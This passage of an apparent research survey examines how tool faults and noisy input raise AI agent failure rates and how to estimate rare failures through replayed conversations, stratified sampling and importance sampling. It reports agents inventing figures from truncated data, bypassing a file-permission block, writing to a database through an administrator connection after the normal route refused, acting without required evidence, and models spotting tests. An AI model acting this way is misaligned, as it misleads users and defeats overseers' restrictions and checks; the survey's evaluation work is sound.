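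The highest rate was for values replaced by "[REDACTED]". Since the definition also covers answers that repeat the placeholder as if it were the value, some of these failures may have been obvious to a user. The lowest rate was for truncated results, which seems to contradict the 38.3% for partial data, probably because the tasks differ. If the text stops before the account balance, the model has no balance to report, but it can still calculate a total from half a sales table.

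An added instruction to write "OK" or "FAILED" as the retrieval status before answering reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%. Kaynar and colleagues tried a more general instruction never to invent data, which reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but with partial data the rate rose from 38% to 40%. With the status instruction, a model that hasn't noticed missing rows would presumably still write "OK". If the tool returned a count such as "50 of 100 rows" with every table, the model could notice that rows were missing.

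### Checking answers against tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, monitor the agents. It could advise an agent on its next step after an error. Before accepting an answer, software checked whether its main figures appeared in the tool outputs, and recalculated sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent had received. The agent could revise a rejected answer once. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of the gain may come from the stronger model's advice rather than the checks.

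When tools returned partial data, the monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The reported total of 32,000 would pass the check because it equals the sum of the received rows. The monitor never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, because no error had appeared.

Cruder checks can do worse than chance. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld an answer after repeated errors or when the answer contained a number found in no tool output. It withheld answers on 186 tasks. Without the monitor, the same model had answered 100 of those tasks wrongly, but 186 tasks picked at random would have included about 130 wrong answers.

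### Sources of faults, and training on them

These experiments use realistic faults, but the researchers chose how often they occurred. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real use by linking each of its 22 kinds of noise to a public bug report or published study. However, a bug report shows that a fault happens, not how often, and the benchmark breaks the first tool call in every run that tests tool errors. Those errors lowered accuracy by an average of about 30 percentage points across 21 models.

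In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated tool faults and varied their rate. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, completed about 64% of customer service tasks without faults. It completed 53% when each call had a 5% chance of failing and 22% when the chance was 40%, with a limit on faults per task. A result at one fault rate therefore can't be assumed to hold at another. The 40% setting was a deliberate stress test.

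They then trained the model on tasks with faults. On new tasks at the 40% setting, its success rate rose from 20.1% to 26.4%. Without this training, giving the model notes on which tools could replace each other and which errors were worth retrying raised the rate to 36.9%. Training and notes together raised it to 40.8%. The notes helped most with faults that produced an error message. When the tool silently returned wrong facts, the notes lowered the success rate by 4.6 points.

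In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) had a language model write both tool faults and user noise. An agent trained on a mixture of clean and noisy runs succeeded 21.5% of the time on noisy delivery tasks, compared with 16.0% after similar training without noise. It also did slightly better on clean tasks. But when every training run contained noise, success fell to 13.3% on noisy tasks and was much lower on clean ones. The noisy tasks came from AgentNoiseBench, which shares several researchers with this study and uses categories of noise similar to the study's own, so the benefit may be smaller for unfamiliar faults.

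Training on noise therefore appears to help agents finish tasks, but these studies reward almost nothing else. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on misspellings and misleading tool descriptions, and its failures after tool errors fell from 808 to 702. Failures where it made no further call fell from 380 to about 240, while those where it made a wrong call rose from 428 to about 462. The scoring gives no credit for giving up, even when the model tells the user that the tool seems to have failed, which can be an honest way to fail. *BENCH2ROBUST* includes impossible tasks in its training but doesn't reward the model for stopping correctly. Such training could make an agent more persistent without making it more careful about what it tries.

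### When a fault becomes a safety matter

A wrong revenue total is an accuracy problem if someone checks it before using it. It is more serious if the agent pays commissions based on it, or if a supervisor relies on the agent's reports to decide whether the system works. A separate danger is that an agent notices a fault and works around it in a way nobody approved.

A test of fault recovery can reward an agent for bypassing a restriction. In their permission tests, Kaynar and colleagues made a file unreadable and normally stopped agents from changing its permissions. When they lifted that block, DeepSeek-V4's correct answers on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. They count this as recovery, which is reasonable for a file in the agent's own temporary folder. On a company's server, the same command might open a file that someone had locked on purpose, and the agent's score would still go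 up. Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 0% to 4.2%, so a weak model may appear to respect restrictions simply because it can't get past them.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (June 2026), states that "unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment". The paper gives this as a reason for simulated tools to reproduce the failures in past sessions, but offers no figure, example or reference to support it. The claim probably reflects experience, since the researchers were working with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. It also fits the two OpenAI incidents described earlier, in which an agent misbehaved after a resource went missing or commands hung.

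"Often" could mean that many tool failures lead to misconduct, or that much misconduct follows a tool failure. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of sessions contain an unexpected failure, that 1 session in 10,000 contains misconduct, and that half of the misconduct follows a failure. Then only 1 in 2,000 sessions with a failure leads to misconduct, though this is still nine times the rate in sessions without one. The remark could therefore be true even if agents handle nearly all failures safely.

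### Harmful actions after ordinary errors

Public reports show that coding agents cause serious damage in ordinary use. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 issue reports and confirmed 547 safety failures, of which they rated 326 high or critical. Data loss occurred in 170. They found that agents that couldn't complete a task often changed the environment, suppressed errors or claimed success without support when they should have stopped. People file such reports because something went wrong, so the counts can't give a rate per session.

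Some of the worst cases begin with the agent's own mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In one, misplaced quotation marks in a command wiped an entire drive. In another, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, which "~" normally means. The tools worked as designed in both cases, so these incidents show how much harm a small error can do, but not how agents respond to tool faults.

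*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more directly relevant controlled experiment. In 43 tasks, an agent had to check certain records before making a change, such as refunding a duplicate charge. Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable, so the agent could no longer confirm that the change was justified. The three agents still made the change in 20 to 23 of the 43 tasks (46.5% to 53.5%). Warning the agents that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect.

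The missing record may not have caused most of those actions, because the same agents often skip checks even when the tool works. On a larger set of similar tasks with every record available, 37% to 67% of their attempts to act came before they had finished checking (39% to 50% for agents built on the stronger models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol). Acting without enough evidence is a fault in itself, but the complete records would have supported these changes, so the experiment measures unjustified actions, not harmful ones.

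None of these studies compares how often agents take unauthorised actions with working tools and with broken ones. An evaluator could do so by adding forbidden routes to the tasks used by Kaynar and colleagues, such as another employee's password in a nearby file. The evaluator would run each task with the tool returning a complete result, an explicit error, a silently truncated table, and a truncated table that includes the full row count. Software would check the log for forbidden steps and for irreversible actions based on incomplete data. Some tasks should leave the agent no permitted route, and in those it would earn full marks for reporting the failure and stopping.

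The evaluator should report results for all runs and, separately, for the runs in which the fault changed what the agent received. To turn these conditional rates into an overall rate, a company needs to know how often each fault occurs. It can count timeouts and denials in its error logs, but silent truncation logs no error, so someone has to compare a sample of stored tool results with the complete data.

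## Sampling natural noise from real use

Error logs show how often tools break, and stored conversations can show how often other kinds of noise occur. If a developer replays a random sample of those conversations with a new model, noise appears in the test about as often as it did in users' messages.

### Deployment simulation

OpenAI uses replays of this kind to forecast how a model will behave after release, a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It has five steps:

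1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. An AI grader checks the replies for each listed kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
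5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the result with the forecast.

Suppose a user pasted a garbled train timetable into ChatGPT in January and asked when the last train left. In March the new model receives the same timetable and question, and its answer counts towards the forecast.

The list had 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about the results of tools. Williams and colleagues made their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They revised the forecasts after the release, when they had improved the replay software but had not yet looked at the real rates. They analysed earlier models in hindsight.

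### Accuracy of the forecasts

Across three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual safety tests, which use difficult prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, predicted it in 7 (54%).

The gap comes from five cases in which replay was right and the difficult prompts were not, with no cases of the reverse. By the exact test described earlier, five results that all favour one method would occur by chance 1 time in 16, so this is encouraging but falls short of the usual standard. Three of the five cases concern extremist content, which the difficult prompts had not produced from any of the models, so they couldn't predict whether it would rise or fall.

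Replay also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. A developer could instead assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories those will be.

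GPT-5.2 lied about tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. Replay successfully predicted a higher rate for GPT-5.4, estimating 198 when the real figure was 207. This result is relevant to noise because the category includes invented tool results, which agents often produce after a fault, but Williams and colleagues don't report how many of these replies followed a fault.

### A 21-fold error

Replay's largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. GPT-5.2 did this in 11 of every 100,000 replies. Replay predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

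To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and conversations were the same as in real use, any difference beyond chance had to come from the replay environment, meaning the software and tools around the model. This environment appears to have caused most of the largest errors, including this one. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replay generated answers with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they say they have since addressed.

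Calculator hacking depends on a tool, as does anything an agent does after a timeout or an empty result. If tools work more reliably in the replay than in real use, the forecast will underestimate the rate of failures that tool noise causes.

### What replay keeps and loses

Replaying a conversation keeps any noise already in its text. A misspelled question, a pasted page header or an earlier tool result with half its rows missing reaches the new model just as it reached the old one.

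The sample lacked other kinds of noise. OpenAI excluded conversations with file attachments for technical reasons, so there were no scans sent as files. It also left out business accounts, temporary chats, users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and traffic from other companies' software. The paper doesn't mention voice sessions, which may have been absent or present only as transcripts, so the results can't be taken as evidence about noisy speech.

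The old model also wrote the earlier replies. If a user sent an unreadable message and the old model guessed at its meaning, the new model inherits that guess, even if it would have asked the user to repeat the message. The new model writes only one reply, so the replay can't show how it would have handled the rest of the conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those experiments didn't measure noise separately.

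The list of misbehaviours covers only some of the outcomes that matter here. "Fabricated facts", for example, requires signs in the model's written reasoning that it knew the information was untrue. A model that misreads a smudged dose and believes its reading would not count, although this is a silent failure. "Conceals uncertainty" would cover some of these cases, but only if the model had noticed the smudge.

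Deployment simulation estimates an overall rate of off-policy behaviour, which most studies of noise don't, but it doesn't separate noisy conversations from clean ones, so it doesn't give the rate for noisy conversations alone. A developer could calculate that rate by labelling the noisy conversations in the sample.

Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests than purpose-built tests are. When asked to distinguish tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replays as tests, close to its 5.4% for real conversations, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of conventional tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, and artificial static or an obviously staged tool failure could easily reveal that it is being tested.

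The model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 0.018% of real conversations but only 0.007% of replays. A commenter on the forum post by Williams and colleagues suggests, without giving data, that tool errors and other surprises prompt such thoughts, and that replays without simulated tools contain fewer of these surprises. If so, the replays had lost some of the natural noise.

### Simulating the tools

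An agent's next step may depend on files, websites and databases that have changed since the original session. A developer can't safely solve this by giving an unreleased model access to live systems, since the model could do the very damage that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model write the tool results. They tried this on the coding sessions of OpenAI employees, and gave the simulator four aids:

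- the original session, so that an identical request could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of past tool requests and results
- read-only access to network services

The original session matters most for reproducing noise. If a service briefly failed in that session, the simulator can make it fail again. This works less well when the new model takes different actions, because it may never make the request that failed.

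A grader model then compared real and simulated versions of the same session and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all of them; 50% would mean that it couldn't tell the two apart. This measures how plausible a session looks, but a simulator could write convincing results and still produce half as many timeouts as real tools do. An evaluator should therefore also count each type of fault in the original and simulated sessions and compare the totals.

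Simulators that always return tidy data would remove this noise. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer service agents before release. Some of the simulated tools return invented data in the same format as the real tools. This let the bank run 100 test conversations in under ten minutes and find faults in how its agents called tools. However, correctly formatted results are a poor test of how an agent handles broken ones.

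OpenAI has since compared two models on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks, replayed with simulated tools (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks for GPT-6 Astra and in 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if no task was flagged for both models, McNemar's statistic would be 13.5, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to add fake users to a test system. The normal route rejected the request, and Astra used an administrator's connection to write the users directly into the database.

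In that case, replay revealed how a model can get around an obstacle. But OpenAI included only tasks whose conversation and files it could recover. Sessions with crashes or lost files are probably harder to recover, so this selection may have removed some of the noisiest ones. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replays. The rate in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models, was 0.76%.

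### WildChat as an option for outsiders

Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's conversations, but they can replay public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat with newer OpenAI models and compared the results with real rates in ChatGPT. WildChat contains 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, which users allowed to be published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

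The forecasts were rough but informative. In the main paper's analysis of three models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's written reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader increased the average error for dishonesty and similar categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance.

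WildChat is a poor guide to agents. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for the six categories closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as for the others. Most WildChat conversations are also short. About 67% have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

WildChat is most useful for studying noise in typed text. An outside evaluator could find messages with real misspellings or pasted debris, have people correct them, and replay both versions several times. That would give an excess failure rate for mistakes users made, along with the share of messages that contain them. The share might be out of date, since people may now type more on phones or dictate their messages. WildChat can't supply examples of background television, faulty tools or long conversations that have been shortened, which are needed to study the other kinds of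 noise.

### Accidental activations of smart speakers

A tester can measure the effect of noise on an always-listening device by exposing it to ordinary sound and counting its mistakes. Two studies from 2020 did this with smart speakers, which are supposed to start recording only when someone says a wake word such as "Alexa".

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of television, containing more than a million words, to seven smart speakers. They did this twice in the United States and twice in Britain. A camera recorded when each speaker lit up, and software checked the subtitles for the wake word. The highest rate was 0.95 accidental activations per hour, or 1.43 per 10,000 words.

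That is probably the rate for one device with one programme. In the American tests, the device with the most accidental activations had 54 distinct ones in 134 hours of material, or about 0.4 per hour. Multiplying the highest rate by the hours that households watch television would overestimate the problem.

In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) tested 11 smart speakers with 24-hour samples of television series, news and speech recordings, a total of 13 days of sound. They played each sample twice, replayed every suspicious passage ten times, and had two people confirm that nobody had said the wake word or a related one. For English wake words, the number of passages that set off a speaker ranged from 9 for "Hey Siri" to 198 for Microsoft's "Cortana".

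The number of accidental activations varied greatly with the source of the sound. Cortana had 29 in a day of the comedy *New Girl* but only one in a day of recorded dinner parties. Schönherr and colleagues attributed the difference to the dinner parties having fewer spoken words. Television is a convenient source of noise, but it doesn't represent everything people say at home.

About six hours of noise without speech or music caused no activations. At the rates for speech, the seven English wake words together would have produced about ten in that time, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. For "Hey Siri" alone, the expected number was only about 0.2, so the lack of activations is almost no evidence about that wake word. Speech isn't always necessary, though, since a ringing phone and a car horn in two of the television series each set off an Amazon speaker.

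The count also depends on where in the system the tester measures. After a speaker lights up, the company's servers check the sound again, and only 8 of 197 accidental activations of Cortana passed that second check. Only those 8 could have led to an unwanted command, though all 197 matter to someone worried about being recorded.

The studies differ on how often a sound that triggers a mistaken activation does so again. Dubois and colleagues found that most activations recurred in less than a quarter of their tests. Schönherr and colleagues found that, for Amazon and Google speakers, about three quarters recurred in at least four of ten replays. The difference is probably partly because Schönherr and colleagues dropped any passage that never set off the speaker again. In general, a tester who keeps only repeatable failures will underestimate the rate of rare failures.

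### A proposed noise stratum

These methods can be combined in the design proposed below, which no laboratory is known to use. The developer divides its traffic into strata, which it samples separately, and takes far more from the noisy stratum than its share of traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest similar sampling for rare failures, followed by a correction for the uneven selection. According to its alignment blog, OpenAI already has a tool, LASER, that uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to pick out valuable data for safety tests.

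Software can flag many noisy sessions automatically:

| Noise | Flag | Clean control |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Low signal-to-noise ratio, or more than one voice | A person re-records the same words in a quiet room |
| Scans | Low OCR confidence | A typed copy, or a better scan of the page |
| Shortened conversations | A record of truncation or compaction | The full conversation |
| Tools | Error messages, timeouts, or fewer rows than the source holds | The complete tool result |

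A signal-to-noise ratio isn't enough to flag noisy audio. Television did the most harm to billing calls when it was about 25 dB quieter than the caller, and a 10 dB threshold would treat those calls as clean. Flags will also miss a confident misreading of a scan or a tool that silently drops rows, so the unflagged stratum still needs its own random sample.

The developer should take the sample before any cleaning. Whisper failed over 100 times as often on uncut YouTube audio as on recordings trimmed to speech, and a pipeline that deletes silence, empty transcripts, attachments or crashed sessions could hide failures in the same way. If a conversation was shortened before it reached the old model, the replay must start from the shortened version, not the longer history in the company's records.

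Making clean controls by hand for 100,000 messages would take too much work. The tester can instead make them for every message that led to a failure and for a random sample of the others, then run both versions of each message several times. The repeated runs matter because some of the original failures will have happened by chance.

Real voice data is available, at least inside companies. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes safety tests based on recordings from users who had agreed to share them. But OpenAI built these tests around cases that its earlier voice models handled badly, and warns that the results don't reflect rates in real use. The card also describes transcribing the recordings before generating the model's responses, but doesn't specify whether the model received the audio or the transcript, which would have lacked most of the noise.

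Noisy data also creates privacy problems that clean data doesn't. A recording with voices in the background includes people who never agreed to be recorded. Software that removes names may miss one that a user misspelled or a speech recogniser mistranscribed. The developer should use only sessions from users who have given permission, keep the recordings on its own systems, delete them after grading, and publish only totals. An outside evaluator could write the flags and grading rules for the developer to run, then check the totals without seeing any conversations. If the software replaces names or numbers, it has to make the same replacements in the noisy and clean versions, or the test will partly measure the effect of the replacements.

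### Dividing the sample

The overall rate is again the sum of *W* × *p* over all strata, where *W* is now a stratum's share of traffic and *p* is its failure rate. Weighting by traffic share corrects for the heavy sampling of noisy sessions.

Suppose that noise affects 1% of messages, that the model fails on 1 in 2,000 of these, and that it fails on 1 in a million clean messages. The overall rate is

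0.01 × 500 per million + 0.99 × 1 per million ≈ 6 per million

Noise is then behind more than 80% of the failures, although 99% of messages are clean.

A uniform sample of 200,000 messages would contain about 2,000 noisy ones and produce 1.2 failures on average. About 30% of such samples would contain no failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, or 5 per million, so the failure rate here, 6 per million, is close to the limit.

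Suppose the tester instead takes 100,000 messages from each stratum. The noisy half should produce about 50 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate on noisy messages to within about 30%. The clean half will most likely produce none, but zero failures in 100,000 messages is compatible with a clean rate of up to about 30 per million, by a rule explained in the next section. An equal split therefore gives a good estimate of the rate on noisy messages but leaves the overall rate anywhere from about 4 to about 36 per million.

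If the main goal is to estimate the overall rate, the best division makes each stratum's sample size proportional to *W* × √*p*, which here means about 37,000 noisy messages and 163,000 clean ones. The last column gives the standard error of the overall estimate, a measure of how far the estimate typically falls from the true 6 per million.

| Sample | Noisy messages | Expected noisy failures | Expected clean failures | Standard error, per million |
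|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2,000 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| Equal split | 100,000 | 50 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Best for overall rate | 37,000 | 18 | 0.16 | 2.7 |

The tester doesn't know the failure rates in advance, so they have to estimate the best division from a small pilot or an earlier model. Even with the best division, they will usually find no failures on clean inputs either, so the failure rate on clean inputs stays poorly known.

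Collecting 100,000 noisy messages means screening about 10 million, because only 1% of messages are noisy. This is feasible if the flags take little compute, since the new model has to answer only the messages that the tester selects.

The overall rate can be right even if the flags are imperfect, as long as the tester samples at random within each stratum and weights the strata by the share of messages that the software flagged. If the flags miss half of the noisy messages, the missed ones raise the failure rate of the stratum labelled clean from 1 to about 3.5 per million, but the weighted sum is still 6 per million. However, the tester would wrongly conclude that noise causes less than half of the failures, and would again be relying on a few rare failures in the larger stratum.

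### Messages from the same session

These calculations assume that each message is independent, but noise tends to bunch failures within a session. If the tester takes *m* messages from each session and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, then *n* messages carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For rare failures, ρ is roughly the chance that a second message fails when another message in the same session has failed. With 20 messages per session and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. A sample of 100,000 messages then carries the information of about 9,500.

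The expected number of failures in the noisy half is still 50, but the actual count is much less predictable. It would typically vary by about 7 in either direction if the messages were independent, but with these clusters it varies by about 23, so one tester might find 27 failures and another 73 with the same model.

Taking one message from each of 100,000 noisy sessions avoids this loss. It requires 20 times as many sessions, but no more replies or grading. If sessions differ in length, the tester has to give more weight to messages from the longer ones, or the result won't be a rate per message.

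Sessions can also be linked. One user's broken microphone may affect fifty calls, and an outage may give thousands of agents the same error within an hour. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often changed more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this. A noise sample should therefore cover several weeks and limit the number of sessions from any one user. If it includes a major outage, the tester should report results with and without the sessions from that outage.

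## Estimating rates too low to count

When failures are very rare, even a well-designed sample of replayed real conversations may contain none. A count of zero still puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but lowering that limit by counting alone soon takes millions of runs. Researchers have therefore tried to learn about rare failures from inputs that nearly cause them, or from altered models that fail more often.

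### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of noisy inputs, and a tester runs *n* of them, chosen independently and at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

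*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a test of 300,000 messages finds no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 failures a day in a service that handles a billion messages a day. If all 300,000 messages were noisy, the limit applies only to the conditional rate, which is the failure rate on noisy messages. If 2% of the service's messages are noisy, that limit allows up to 200 failures a day among them. The excess failure rate has the same upper limit, because it can't be larger than the failure rate on noisy messages.

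The rule assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. Clustering can raise the limit more. In the earlier example of noisy sessions, 100,000 messages carried as much information as about 9,500 independent ones, so zero failures in all 100,000 would give a limit of about 1 in 3,200 instead of 1 in 33,000.

To estimate a rate rather than just put an upper bound on it, the tester needs to observe some failures. With *k* failures, the standard error is about 1/√*k* of the estimate, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, observing that many takes about 10 million runs.

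### Two sources of chance

Whether the model fails in use depends on which noisy input it receives and which output it samples. Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that the model fails on input *x*. The conditional rate is the average of *p*(*x*) over all the noisy inputs users send.

Very different models can have the same average failure rate. One model might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on each noisy input. Another might always fail on 1 noisy input in 100,000 and never on the rest. Running a single input 300,000 times would produce about three failures from the first model and almost certainly none from the second. Running 300,000 different inputs once each would produce about three failures from either.

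A tester who runs 1,000 inputs 300 times each gets 300,000 outputs. If none is a failure, the average failure rate on those 1,000 inputs is probably below 1 in 100,000. But the test included only 1,000 inputs, so the model could still fail every time on up to 3 in 1,000 of the inputs that users send.

### Forecasting from the riskiest inputs

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability, *p*(*x*), as the probability that the query causes a failure. A query that causes a failure once in 10,000 tries will probably look safe if a tester runs it once, but its elicitation probability isn't zero. A tester can therefore use the largest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the largest ones among many more queries. The forecast accounts for randomness in which queries arrive and, through their elicitation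 probabilities, randomness in the model's outputs.

The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives conditions under which the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

ln(share of queries that score above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Here *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment of *n* queries, the riskiest one should be roughly the 1-in-*n* query, so they set the share to 1/*n* and solve for its score:

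ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 noisy messages, the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁸ for the 1-in-100 message and 10⁻⁴ for the 1-in-1,000 message. The exponent halves each time the number of messages grows tenfold, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the riskiest of 10,000 messages and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest of 100,000.

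Jones and colleagues had a language model write many requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the results for up to 500,000, and compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into multiples, so a 50-fold error means the forecast was 50 times too high or too low.

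| What they forecast | Error using the ten highest scores | Error using a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest request | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of requests above a set elicitation probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 requests) | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The forecasts for the riskiest request were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimating less often is safer, but a 50-fold error is still large. With an error that size, the actual number of failures could be 4 or 10,000 a day when the forecast is 200.

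In most of these tests, a failure meant that the model produced one specific harmful sentence. Software can calculate the probability of that sentence without sampling replies. A smaller test sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a keyword indicating failure. The method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest request would produce such a reply more than half the time.

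In another experiment, Jones and colleagues varied the developer's instructions and measured how often Claude answered multiple-choice questions with a misaligned choice, such as one that increased its own power. This is closer to natural noise because nobody was trying to misuse the model. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05. In tests where no instruction had yet made the misaligned answer the likelier one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the error rose to 0.14, only slightly better than the bell curve's 0.18.

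### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. The tester samples from an altered model, often called the proposal, that fails much more often. Each failure then receives a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With *k* samples,

estimated rate = (1/*k*) × Σ (weights of the failures)

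Suppose a model misreports the dose in 1 of every 10,000 replies to a blurred photograph. In 500 replies, it would most likely make no such error. An altered version that misreports the dose in 1 of every 10 replies would make about 50 errors. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write each of those 50 replies, each gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimated rate for the original model is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

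This can go wrong if the altered model makes only some kinds of failure more common. Suppose the original model misreports the dose in 8 of every 100,000 replies and orders the medicine without permission in another 2. The altered model misreports the dose in 16% of replies but places unauthorised orders no more often than before. A test of 500 altered replies will contain about 80 misreported doses, each with a weight of 1/2,000. Only about one such test in 100 will contain an unauthorised order. The estimate will therefore usually be 20% too low and miss the more serious failure. When an unauthorised order does appear, it has a weight of 1, and the estimate is about 21 times the true rate.

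In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed request. Their method accounts for randomness in the output but not in the input. They sample from an altered version of the model, which they make by comparing the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples and adding a multiple of the difference as it writes. To keep the importance weights from becoming too uneven, they also mix in the original model's word choices or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens.

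Angell and colleagues tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

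The evidence is weaker for the rarest failures. The reference estimates came from 10,000 ordinary replies, which would contain no failures 37% of the time if the true rate were 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no failures in the reference from this comparison, so it can't show whether their much smaller estimates, some as low as 5 in a trillion, are accurate.

Their results also show why testing one input isn't enough. A language model reworded each request in 25 ways that weren't meant to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful reply rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the riskiest rewording. A typical rewording would matter less, and rewording isn't noise, but an estimate for one misspelled message still may not hold for another.

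In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of much rarer events, also for a fixed input. Their method trains the altered model by changing its weights, and doesn't need an example of the failure to start. They tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, whose true probabilities they calculated independently. For a set of events rarer than 1 in 10 million that depended on whether certain tokens appeared, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events this rare on GPT-2 were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Both models tested were small, and whether certain tokens appear is much easier to define than whether an agent's action was unauthorised.

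### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare failure through a chain of less rare events. It needs a score that rises as the model gets closer to failing. Suppose a voice agent has just asked a customer to confirm an order, and a fan is humming in the background. The score could be the probability that the speech recogniser gives to the word "okay". The tester then works in stages:

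1. Sample 1,000 versions of the fan noise and score each one.
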